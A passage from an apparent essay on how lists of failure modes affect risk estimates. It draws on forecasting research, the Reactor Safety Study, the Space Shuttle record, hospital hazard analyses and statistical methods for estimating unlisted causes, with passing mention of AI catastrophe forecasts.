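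|---|---|---|
| Keep the 95% and shrink the pathways to fit | 5% | 95% |
| Subtract 2.5 points from all four answers | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Divide all four answers by 1.1 | 13.6% | 86.4% |
| Keep the pathways and lower the 95% to fit | 15% | 85% |

All four repairs are coherent, and the highest total is three times the lowest. In every row except the second, the pathways make up 27%, 33% and 40% of the risk, as in the first example. An analyst can therefore use rescaling to divide a risk among its causes, if the forecaster has judged their relative sizes well. To estimate how large the risk is, the analyst has to choose which of the forecaster's answers to trust, and the rules of probability don't determine that choice. Adding a catch-all would make the list complete but would add another uncertain number.

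The guarantee for subtraction doesn't settle whether lists make forecasts more accurate either. It applies to the combined score for all four answers, which improves by only 0.0025. If no catastrophe happens, the forecaster's original 95% is closer to the truth than the repaired 92.5%.

### Correcting for the number of categories

Probabilities can add up to 100% and still depend on how the question was divided into categories. Fox and Clemen found this even among leading decision analysts. Checking the sum therefore won't reveal this dependence, but asking different groups about different sets of categories might.

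If judgments are a blend of knowledge and equal shares, as Clemen and Ulu suggest, an analyst can estimate how much of each went into them. In the earlier example, catastrophe got 6.8% when it was one of two categories and 10.9% when it was split into ten kinds, with one category for no catastrophe. The equal share for catastrophe went up from 50% to 90.9%. The weight on equal shares is therefore

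(10.9 − 6.8) / (90.9 − 50) = 0.10

and removing it from the first answer gives

(6.8 − 0.10 × 50) / 0.90 = 2%

which is the probability that the forecasters' knowledge supported.

This works perfectly with invented data, but real groups differ by chance. If the second group's average were two points lower, at 8.9%, the corrected estimate would be about 4.5%. If it were two points higher, at 12.9%, the corrected estimate would be below zero. The weight might also change with the number of categories. For rare events, the comparison is probably better as a warning than as a correction. Averaging over several reasonable sets of categories would limit the influence of any one set, but the average could still be far too high if every set has many more kinds of catastrophe than safe outcomes.

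### Learning from events that can be scored

By scoring lists on ordinary events, forecasters can learn whether they tend to produce impossible totals, whether vivid detail sways them, and whether they respond to the number of categories. This is useful for forecasting unprecedented events too, because there isn't much reason to think these tendencies disappear when the subject is AI. For example, people who respond to detail in scenarios about Canada will probably respond to it in scenarios about AI systems that deceive their operators.

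Forecasters can't easily learn whether their starting estimates are too high or too low. A list that raises probabilities helps people who underestimate how long a task takes and harms people who overestimate the chance of political change. Forecasters can't use past scores to find out which group they belong to when the catastrophe they are predicting has never happened. The experts in Tetlock's study and the Bright Line Watch surveys gave estimates that were too high, which is some evidence against assuming that AI forecasters' estimates are too low. But the events in those studies were common enough for experts to hear about them constantly, and experts may neglect a danger that nobody has ever reported on.

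Forecasting skill carries over to new kinds of questions better than a tendency to overestimate or underestimate does. LeCompte reports that people who did well on short-range questions also did well on long-range questions and on questions outside their own field. That is a reason to ask good forecasters about AI, but it doesn't show that a particular list of failure modes would improve their answers.

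Forecasts of rare events are also difficult to score. Suppose a hundred unrelated events each have a true probability of 8%. One forecaster correctly gives each of them 8%, and another gives each of them 5%. The first forecaster gets the better Brier score only if at least seven of the events happen, and there is a 30% chance that fewer will. If the true probability were 5%, the forecaster who said 5% would score worse about 23% of the time. Someone asking whether a forecaster was right to raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 8% after making a list has only one event to score, and it may be decades away.

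Researchers have scored a few forecasts of slower and rarer changes by waiting decades for the outcomes. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) took forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about matters such as national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, and scored them in 2022. They also examined how the results would differ under alternative histories. The experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but a nuclear war would have eliminated it. So even after 25 years or more, conclusions about who forecasts well can depend on whether one very unlikely event occurs.

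Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) accept some of these limits in a reply to Nassim Taleb, a critic of forecasting tournaments who writes about extreme risks. They say their research was meant to help intelligence analysts, which required questions that resolve quickly, and never aimed to estimate the chance of extreme events. They describe tournament forecasters as trying to catch as many real events as they can with few false alarms, and Taleb as wanting warnings of dangers to the whole system even if many turn out to be false.

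A false alarm does less harm than leaving a society unprepared, but people can account for that when they decide what to do, without using a list that inflates the probability. If a precaution costs one unit and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%, so a government that believes the risk is 3% should already pay for it. If a list inflates the estimate to 15%, the government will still pay for this precaution, but it will also pay for others that cost up to 15 units and are worth only three.

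## How complete engineers' lists have proved

Engineers have more outcomes to learn from than people who forecast unprecedented catastrophes. They have listed the failure modes of reactors and rockets for decades, and some of those machines have since had accidents. After an accident, investigators can check whether its cause was on the list and what probability the engineers gave it. A calculated risk can be too low because they gave a listed cause too small a probability or because they left a cause out, and a longer list corrects only the second error.

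### How the Reactor Safety Study got its figure

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. The fuel in a commercial reactor had never overheated and melted, so he had no such accidents to count. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he proposed calculating the probabilities of countless chains of component failures and combining them.

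His team published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. They used fault trees together with event trees, which start from one fault and trace what could follow it. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and a fault tree shows that the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. That sequence then melts a core once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team added up the sequences that end in a core melt and estimated a total of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000).

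Rasmussen's team could not include every sequence. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), an outside review of the study, points out that a real reactor has perhaps billions of paths from a first fault to a final outcome. The team picked out a relatively small number that they considered important. They also analysed only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. In one of the two, an automatic pump trip had cut the calculated probability of one kind of core melt tenfold, but many of the 98 had no such trip.

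### The critics and the Lewis review

The Union of Concerned Scientists criticized the study in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). Critics of such assessments feared that they missed pathways to an accident. Even if this study did, its total could still have been too high, because it also left out ways in which people prevent accidents. Lewis and colleagues note that the study gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and considered this a major source of overestimation.

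Lewis and colleagues thought it impossible to list every sequence, so they asked whether the missing ones would at least double the overall risk. Nobody had found such a sequence in the three years since the study came out. Some of the reviewers concluded that unidentified sequences could multiply the risk by a small factor at most, because several hundred reactor-years of operation should have revealed early signs of anything worse. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be so confident about the sum of many known and unknown sequences in such a complex system.

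The reviewers had more definite complaints about causes that Rasmussen's team had considered. They were not convinced by the team's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk, and they were scathing about its treatment of common-mode failures.

Their main example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which operators use to stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. Rasmussen's team worked out two extremes. If each rod fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000, all three fail with a probability of 10⁻¹². If one rod failure in 100 takes the other rods with it, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team then took the square root of the product:

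√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average of the same two figures is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues saw no good reason for the team's choice and wrote that its arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They preferred an estimate based on an actual shutdown system found inoperable during a test in Germany. That estimate put the probability of shutdown failure at four to five times the study's figure. A longer list would not have helped here, because the team had already listed this failure.

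Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error was too narrow. Slovic and colleagues say one reason is that Rasmussen's team set its bounds using a procedure that makes people overconfident in experiments. When people give a range that they believe has a 98% chance of containing the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time. In another test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the actual height, and none of the ranges contained it.

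The nuclear industry was more satisfied with the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which draws on reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the study's figures were probably too high and that, if they were too low, it was by a factor of less than four. In January 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate.

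### Three core melts

About two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Reactor cores also melted at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compare these three accidents with about 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. The observed rate is 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's figure.

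Benjamin and colleagues blame most of the gap between the Rasmussen study's estimate and the actual accident rate on causes that the study left out. At Three Mile Island, the control room's instruments did not give the operators adequate information, and Rasmussen's team had not allowed for this when they calculated the chance of losing emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk. That leaves one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's figure, so on this reading the team's estimate was roughly correct for the causes it listed.

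That reading depends on how broadly one describes a cause. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues had noted that the study ranked human error and small losses of coolant among the important contributors to risk, and complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this. At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a stuck valve, and operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The study had listed this general pathway but not the reason the operators went wrong. Someone who counts broad pathways could therefore say that the study listed the cause but gave it too low a probability.

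Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk, but reply that a single accident could be bad luck. One accident also can't confirm the study's probabilities for known causes. A record of one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 590,000 reactor-years to one in 2,700.

The comparison with the study's 1 in 20,000 also depends on which accidents and years one counts:

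| What to count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Multiple of the study's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Every reactor that melted, including three at Fukushima | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.7 |
| The accidents except Chernobyl | 2 | 15,000 | 1 in 7,500 | 2.7 |
| Fukushima only | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |
| The early years only | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |

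Three accidents are a small sample on which to judge the study. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the expected number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be 0.75, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. That is evidence against the study's central figure, but the observed rate of 1 in 5,000 is still just inside its stated range. Chernobyl is also a questionable test of the study, because Rasmussen's team analysed American reactors and Chernobyl had a Soviet design that American power companies did not use. The third row leaves out that accident but still counts the years that Soviet reactors ran.

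The comparison understates the study's error because later upgrades made reactors safer. Rasmussen's team had found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to core melts in one of their two reactors, and by 1978 engineers had dealt with it wherever it applied. After Three Mile Island, they also redesigned control room instruments. Many of the 15,000 reactor-years therefore came from safer plants than the ones the team studied. For this reason, Benjamin and colleagues also consider the first 4,000 reactor-years alone, and conclude that the risk in 1975 was four to ten times the study's figure. The factor of ten is probably too high, since a count that stops soon after an accident tends to overstate the rate.

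The study's total was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of a few. The evidence that missing causes were the main reason is weaker, because it depends on how one classifies two accidents.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986, hot gas burned through rubber O-ring seals in one of the Space Shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and the crew died. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. He reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000.

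Estimates for the main engines alone varied just as much. Management said 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre said 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Yet the engines had already failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, the equivalent of 500 flights by one engine. Three of those failures came in the second half of that time, when the engineers had already fixed many early faults. Longer lists of causes seem unlikely to explain a thousandfold disagreement about the same engine.

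NASA later calculated the Shuttle's risk at different points in the programme, using its latest probabilistic risk assessment and 30 years of flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) puts the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then estimated that the same model would have given about 1 in 42 without the lessons of Challenger and of Columbia, which was lost in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank punctured its wing.

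| Source of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management, as Feynman reports | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wiggins, an early analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Working engineers, as Feynman reports | About 1 in 100 |
| Model without the two accidents' lessons, first flight | 1 in 42 |
| Weatherwax, an early analysis | 1 in 35 |
| Model with all lessons, first flight | 1 in 12 |

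Benjamin and colleagues got from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42 by lowering the probabilities of two causes, debris strikes during the ascent and catastrophic failure of a booster. They gave each its probability from the Shuttle's last years, around 1 in 1,000. Both causes stayed in the model, so in this calculation wrong probabilities for listed causes explain the whole difference, 5.9 of the 8.3 percentage points of risk on the first flight.

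IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that the shuttle's original designers had not envisaged O-ring erosion, so it was missing at first from the list of failure modes. By 1986, several flights had come back with eroded seals, and officials knew about the problem but gave it far too low a probability. Feynman describes how they explained the danger away. When the erosion on one flight reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the erosion varied or how deep it might go next time.

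Those two causes explain only a small part of management's error. Even without the lessons of the two accidents, the model's risk was about 2,400 times management's figure, and adding those lessons multiplies it by only another 3.5. The model also includes 30 years of other lessons, so engineers in 1981 may not have known every cause behind the 1 in 42. But most of management's error must have come from how it judged dangers its own engineers knew about.

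NASA already had lists of such dangers. According to the National Academies, engineers sorted critical parts by the worst effect their failure could have, and parts that could destroy the vehicle went into the most serious category. NASA's policy was not to fly with parts on the critical items list, so engineers wrote a justification for keeping each one, which managers used to grant a waiver. The categories covered only how bad a failure would be, so adding more parts to the list would not have shown management that its estimate of 1 in 100,000 was wrong.

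Challenger was lost on the Shuttle's 25th flight. If the risk on each flight had been 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, the chance of losing at least one crew by then would have been 0.025%. It would have been 22% at 1 in 100, 45% at 1 in 42 and 89% at 1 in 12. The accident therefore discredits management's estimate but can't show which of the others was best. The 1 in 12 estimate comes from a model that analysts built after they knew what had gone wrong, so they may have given those causes too much weight.

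Formal assessments of the Shuttle's risk did not converge quickly. Benjamin and colleagues report limited assessments that put the risk at 1 in 131 and, in 1998, at 1 in 234, and full ones that range from 1 in 161 to 1 in 90. The risk itself also changed. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, more debris hit the Shuttle, and the model's estimate of the risk rose by about 80%. A list of failure modes that was adequate before that change could have been badly incomplete afterwards.

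Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights because NASA had not addressed the main causes. It fell substantially only after major events such as the two accidents made those causes obvious. Designers can sometimes learn from an earlier system's failures. The Thor rocket failed in five of its first ten launches, and engineers replaced its unreliable components when they developed the Delta rocket from it. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that Delta began with almost no extra risk from unknown or underappreciated causes.

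### Checking one list against another

Most lists are never tested by an accident as severe as Challenger or Three Mile Island. Analysts can still look for omissions by having a second team examine the same process or by using a second method. Hospitals have tried this with failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team maps the steps of a process and lists what could go wrong at each one.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared a healthcare version of this method with a "what if" technique at a clinic for patients taking drugs to prevent blood clots. They also checked both against risks people had identified by looking back. They were cautious because earlier research had found some of these methods unreliable, meaning that repeating the analysis can give a different result.

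The overlap between two lists can be a misleading measure of how complete they are. Suppose two teams each list 50 failures and 20 appear on both lists. Together they have found 80, so each team has missed at least 30. But if the 20 shared failures cause 95% of the harm, both lists are nearly complete for the purpose of estimating risk. Conversely, two teams with the same training might produce identical lists that omit the same serious danger.

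Incident records are a better check because they show how often each failure happens. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) checked two teams' analyses of how staff use the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin against incident reports from a group of British hospitals. They also showed the teams' findings to other healthcare professionals. Incident reports have gaps too, since they cover only failures that have already happened and that somebody noticed and reported.

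Analysts seldom compare the lists that different methods produce. In radiotherapy, *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 49 of 62 studies used a single method and 12 used two. Readers of the 49 single-method studies can see which failure modes each team found, but have no second list to suggest which ones it missed.

### What an unaided guess would have been

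The Reactor Safety Study shows that experts can build a very detailed tree and probably still get too low a total. Whether the tree helped depends on what the same experts would have estimated without it, but Lewis and colleagues say that nobody on Rasmussen's team supplied a subjective probability for a core melt as a whole. If the team would have guessed 1 in 100,000, using the tree brought their estimate closer to the observed rate of 1 in 5,000, but if they would have guessed 1 in 5,000, it made their estimate less accurate.

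The Shuttle estimates do not provide this comparison either, because NASA's managers and engineers differed in more than their use of lists. Feynman suggests that the managers may have exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding, or may have believed their figure because they communicated so badly with the engineers. The two early analyses in the table don't show that formal work reliably helps, since one gave a risk at least 28 times as high as the other.

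One of the better estimates came from counting past failures. Feynman reports that the range safety officer, who was responsible for protecting people near the launch site, found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care could bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two boosters, so even with that care the risk from boosters alone would be about 1 in 50 per flight. This is much closer to NASA's later estimate than management's figure was, and calculating it doesn't require a list of the ways a booster can fail.

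Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir is first filled, but that engineers typically don't calculate a probability of failure for a new dam. The engineers of the Teton Dam in Idaho, which collapsed in 1976, had been certain that they had solved the many serious problems that came up during construction. A reminder of how often new dams fail might have done more to correct their confidence than another item on their list of problems.

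## Estimating the probability of what is not on the list

The failure rate of new dams includes failures from causes that no engineer has thought of, because a collapsed dam counts as a failure whatever the cause. An estimate built from a list must include a separate allowance for unlisted causes, however long the list is, because some causes will always be missing from it. Every method for estimating their probability requires information from outside the list, such as a record of past incidents or a second team's list.

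### Causes seen only once

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked on this problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Suppose a factory has traced each of its 200 recorded incidents to a cause, and 14 of the causes appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will have a new cause is

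causes seen exactly once / all incidents = 14 / 200 = 7%

We can see why this works by taking one incident out of the record at random and looking for its cause among the other 199. The cause is missing only if the incident was one of the 14. So 7% of the incidents would have surprised someone who knew about all the others, and the next incident should be about as likely to surprise someone who knows all 200.

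Statisticians call the total probability of everything not yet seen the missing mass. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) illustrates it with coloured balls drawn from an urn and put back. If each colour's probability is estimated as its share of the draws so far, the estimates add up to 100% and leave nothing for colours not yet drawn. In the same way, a safety analyst who divides all future incidents among the recorded causes leaves no probability for unrecorded ones.

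A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimator in *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), predicts how many new causes will turn up in further incidents. Suppose 6 of the factory's causes appear twice and 3 appear three times. The next 100 incidents, half as many as in the record, should then reveal about

0.5 × 14 − 0.5² × 6 + 0.5³ × 3 = 5.9

new causes, leaving out smaller terms for causes seen more often. The factory can check this prediction when those incidents have happened.

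Both estimates assume that future incidents come from the same source as past ones, so they are of little use for a factory that has just replaced its machinery. They can also be wrong by chance. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of the Good-Turing estimate at about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. For 200 incidents, that is a root-mean-square error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is large compared with an estimate of 7%.

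The method is least reliable when the missing mass is small. If every cause in the record appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, yet a cause responsible for one incident in 1,000 has an 82% chance of being absent from a record of 200 incidents. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator of the missing mass is consistent for every distribution, so any estimate must rely on some assumption about how common rare causes are.

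The estimate also depends on how finely investigators describe causes. Sixty incidents filed under "operator error" count as one familiar cause, but they may become 60 causes seen once if investigators note which operator misread which dial. The estimate is 100% if every incident gets its own category and zero if they all share one. Analysts therefore need to choose the categories before they count incidents.

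Even a good estimate of the missing mass doesn't give the probability of a disaster. If the factory has 20 incidents a year, an average of 1.4 of them should have new causes. To estimate the risk of an explosion, an analyst would also need to know the chance that such an incident destroys the building, and can't learn that from 200 minor incidents. Similarly, an analyst could use a record of chatbot errors to estimate how likely the next error is to have an unfamiliar cause, but not how likely people are to lose control of an AI system.

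The 7% also does not apply to any particular feared cause. As *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out, results about the missing mass cover only the total probability of everything unseen. A named cause that has not appeared in 200 incidents could still account for about 1.5% of incidents overall, since a cause that common has a 5% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size.

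### Two teams looking for the same hazards

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for lists. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards in a chemical plant, another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 hazards, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the hazards in the plant, there are

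30 × 24 / 12 = 60

in total. The teams have found 42 different hazards between them, so 18 are still missing.

This estimate depends heavily on the overlap. With 15 shared hazards, the total would be 48 and 9 would still be missing. With 9 shared hazards, the total would be 80 and 35 would be missing.

The calculation assumes that a hazard on the first team's list is no easier for the second team to find than any other. In practice, both teams will probably notice the obvious ones. Suppose the plant has 15 obvious hazards, of which each team finds 12, and 90 obscure ones, of which the first team finds 18 and the second finds 12. If their searches are otherwise independent, the expected overlap is 12 × 12 / 15 = 9.6 obvious hazards and 18 × 12 / 90 = 2.4 obscure ones. The total is still 12, so the formula still gives 60 hazards. But the plant has 105, so 63 are on neither list, rather than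 18.

If the teams instead divide the work, with one concentrating on electrical faults and the other on leaks, their lists will overlap little and the estimated total will be too high. For AI risks, the estimate is more likely to be too low, because people who write such lists tend to have read the same reports. An estimate of 18 missing pathways would then be a minimum, and it would not measure the risk they pose.

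### Safety margins from earlier machines

Engineers can also look at how much risk analysts missed in similar machines. Benjamin and colleagues used the accident records of rockets and reactors to propose margins for "unknown and underappreciated" risks. Their margin ratio is the risk from those sources divided by the risk from known causes, so

total risk = known risk × (1 + margin ratio)

The right-hand column of this table applies the formula to a system with a known risk of 1 in 1,000.

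| Margin ratio | Kind of system | Main record behind it | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses, and the risk has levelled off | Four rocket programmes after 125 flights | 1 in 1,000 |
| About 1 | New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | Delta rocket | 1 in 500 |
| About 2 | New technology, with moderate time pressure, or with more pressure but safety ahead of cost | Atlas rocket | 1 in 333 |
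| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Space Shuttle | 1 in 200 |
| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, and safety well behind cost or schedule | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets | 1 in 100 |

A designer can also use the ratio to work backward from an acceptable total risk. If NASA will accept a total risk of 1 in 100 on the first flight and the ratio is 4, the risk from known causes must be no higher than 1 in 500.

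The ratios are based on a few programmes and rough comparisons. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the Shuttle's total risk before its 25th flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted at the time, a ratio of 4. For Atlas the total was about three times the known risk, and for Molniya and Soyuz about ten times. They had no risk assessments for the early rockets, so they inferred the known part of the risk from the pattern of failures. They also cite Delta for the ratio of 1, although their analysis of Delta found almost no extra risk.

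The finding that new launch systems fail more often seems fairly robust. Across 19 launch systems worldwide, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. In the four programmes that Benjamin and colleagues examined closely, the total risk halved after about 40 flights while hidden problems still made up most of it, because engineers fixed each problem once it had caused a failure. The margin for a new system should therefore shrink with experience. Nobody could learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone, although people might learn from smaller failures.

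Benjamin and colleagues use a ratio instead of a fixed amount because fixing a known problem often also reduces unknown ones. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for damage from foam. That also protected crews against damage from tiny meteoroids and orbiting debris. They accept that a narrower repair would not have this benefit.

But a fixed ratio gives odd results when a list grows. Suppose the listed risk is 1 in 1,000 and the ratio is 4, for a total of 5 in 1,000. The engineers then discover another cause, also with a risk of 1 in 1,000. If they keep the ratio at 4, the total doubles to 10 in 1,000, even though the margin already covered the new cause. To keep the total at 5 in 1,000, they would have to lower the ratio to 1.5. They might reasonably lower it by less if the discovery made them suspect they had missed more than they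 thought.

The margins also assume that analysts have done a full risk assessment whose results are consistent with those for similar systems with long operating records. Benjamin and colleagues warn against applying the margins to assessments that knowingly leave out important sources of risk. A forecaster's list of AI pathways doesn't meet the assumption, because no similar system has a long operating record. Multiplying by these ratios can also give a probability above 100%. If the listed risk is 15% and the unlisted risk is nine times as large, the total is 150%.

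### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A list can omit a cause because the theory or model behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report's figure is the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

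Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility that the report is sound adds almost exactly one in a million to the reader's estimate of the risk, and the possibility that it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million. Most of the total of 11 in a million comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly improve the reader's estimate.

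A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a model-based estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best. They treat this as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also report that hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and consider one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess for risk analysts.

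Ord and colleagues divide an analysis into its theory, model and calculations to estimate the chance of a flaw more carefully. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being sound, the model a 99% chance given a sound theory, and the calculations a 98% chance given both, the whole analysis has a 96.9% chance of being sound. A missing failure mode is a flaw in the model. Almost every list misses something, but a model can still count as sound, because Ord and colleagues require only that it be adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features with the precision the question requires.

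The weakest part of the method is the estimate of the risk if the analysis is flawed. In the example, changing this estimate from 1% to 0.01% cuts the total risk from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million, and changing it to 10% raises the total to 101 in a million. Experience with retractions or drug doses provides no evidence about which estimate is right.

Critics could also object that more uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean more risk. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but reply that if the reported risk is tiny, almost any other figure is higher. This reply doesn't work for larger risks. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 10% risk from a list of AI pathways, and there is a 20% chance that the analysis is flawed. If the risk is 30% when the analysis is flawed, the total rises to 14%, but if it is 5%, the total falls to 9%. Forecasters using the formula for AI risks in this range therefore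 need to consider errors in both directions.

Some doubt about an analysis always remains, but a separate argument for the same conclusion can reduce it. If two independent arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two arguments that rely on the same theory are not independent and offer much less reassurance.

The method suits debates about very small probabilities, such as the one over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Few people would claim that their own reasoning is anywhere near that reliable, so the real risk depends almost entirely on whether the physics could be wrong and what would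 happen if it were.

### Whether the catch-all can have a probability

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can sensibly give a probability to "something we haven't thought of". *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) quotes Salmon on its "utter intractability". People judge a named hypothesis by asking how well it would explain the evidence, but they can't do this for a catch-all, because it doesn't predict anything in particular.

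*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses, that the kitchen is clean and each dish has a 1% chance of infection, or that it is careless and each dish has a 20% chance. All five dishes test positive. The chance of this is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, if the kitchen is clean, and 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, if it is careless. If she considered the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless.

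Then she realizes that the test strips might be contaminated, which would make every dish test positive. If she gives all three hypotheses equal initial probabilities, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen. She had been nearly certain because she assumed that one of her two original hypotheses was true.

Philosophers of science have long discussed hypotheses that no one has thought of yet, which Stanford calls "unconceived alternatives". Wenmackers and Romeijn group them into a catch-all hypothesis and give it a probability, τ, that is above zero and below one but has no definite value. They multiply the probability of each named hypothesis by 1 − τ. This factor cancels when an analyst compares two named hypotheses, so she can still say how much likelier one is than the other. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she takes its probability out of τ and keeps the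 ratios among the old ones.

If τ, the probability that the truth is not on the list, has no value, a reasoner can say how likely a hypothesis is only on the assumption that the truth is among those she has named. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation, but it is a serious one for a forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 5% probability, assuming that the future is one of the outcomes they have considered. If τ were 10%, the overall risk would be between 4.5% and 14.5%, depending on how likely the unconsidered outcomes are to be catastrophic. Without a value for τ, the forecaster can compare the listed pathways to catastrophe but can't estimate the total risk.

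Under standard conditions, people who update their probabilities on enough evidence will converge on the true hypothesis. A later paper, *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021), finds that this scheme loses that guarantee and offers a version that keeps a form of it. Guarantees about unlimited evidence matter less for unprecedented catastrophes, where forecasters have little evidence to learn from.

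In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) allow for a "subjective catch-all", which stands for possibilities a person suspects they have left out. It can have both a probability and a utility, meaning a number for how good or bad the result would be. They doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be.

Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer the plan in every scenario they can describe and still reject it because of scenarios they can't describe. Suppose the described scenarios have a combined probability of 90% and an average utility of +10, compared with doing nothing. If the catch-all for all other scenarios has a probability of 10% and a utility of −200, the expected utility is 9 − 20 = −11. They suggest that people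 can learn from past surprises when to expect more, particularly when a situation is new or complex.

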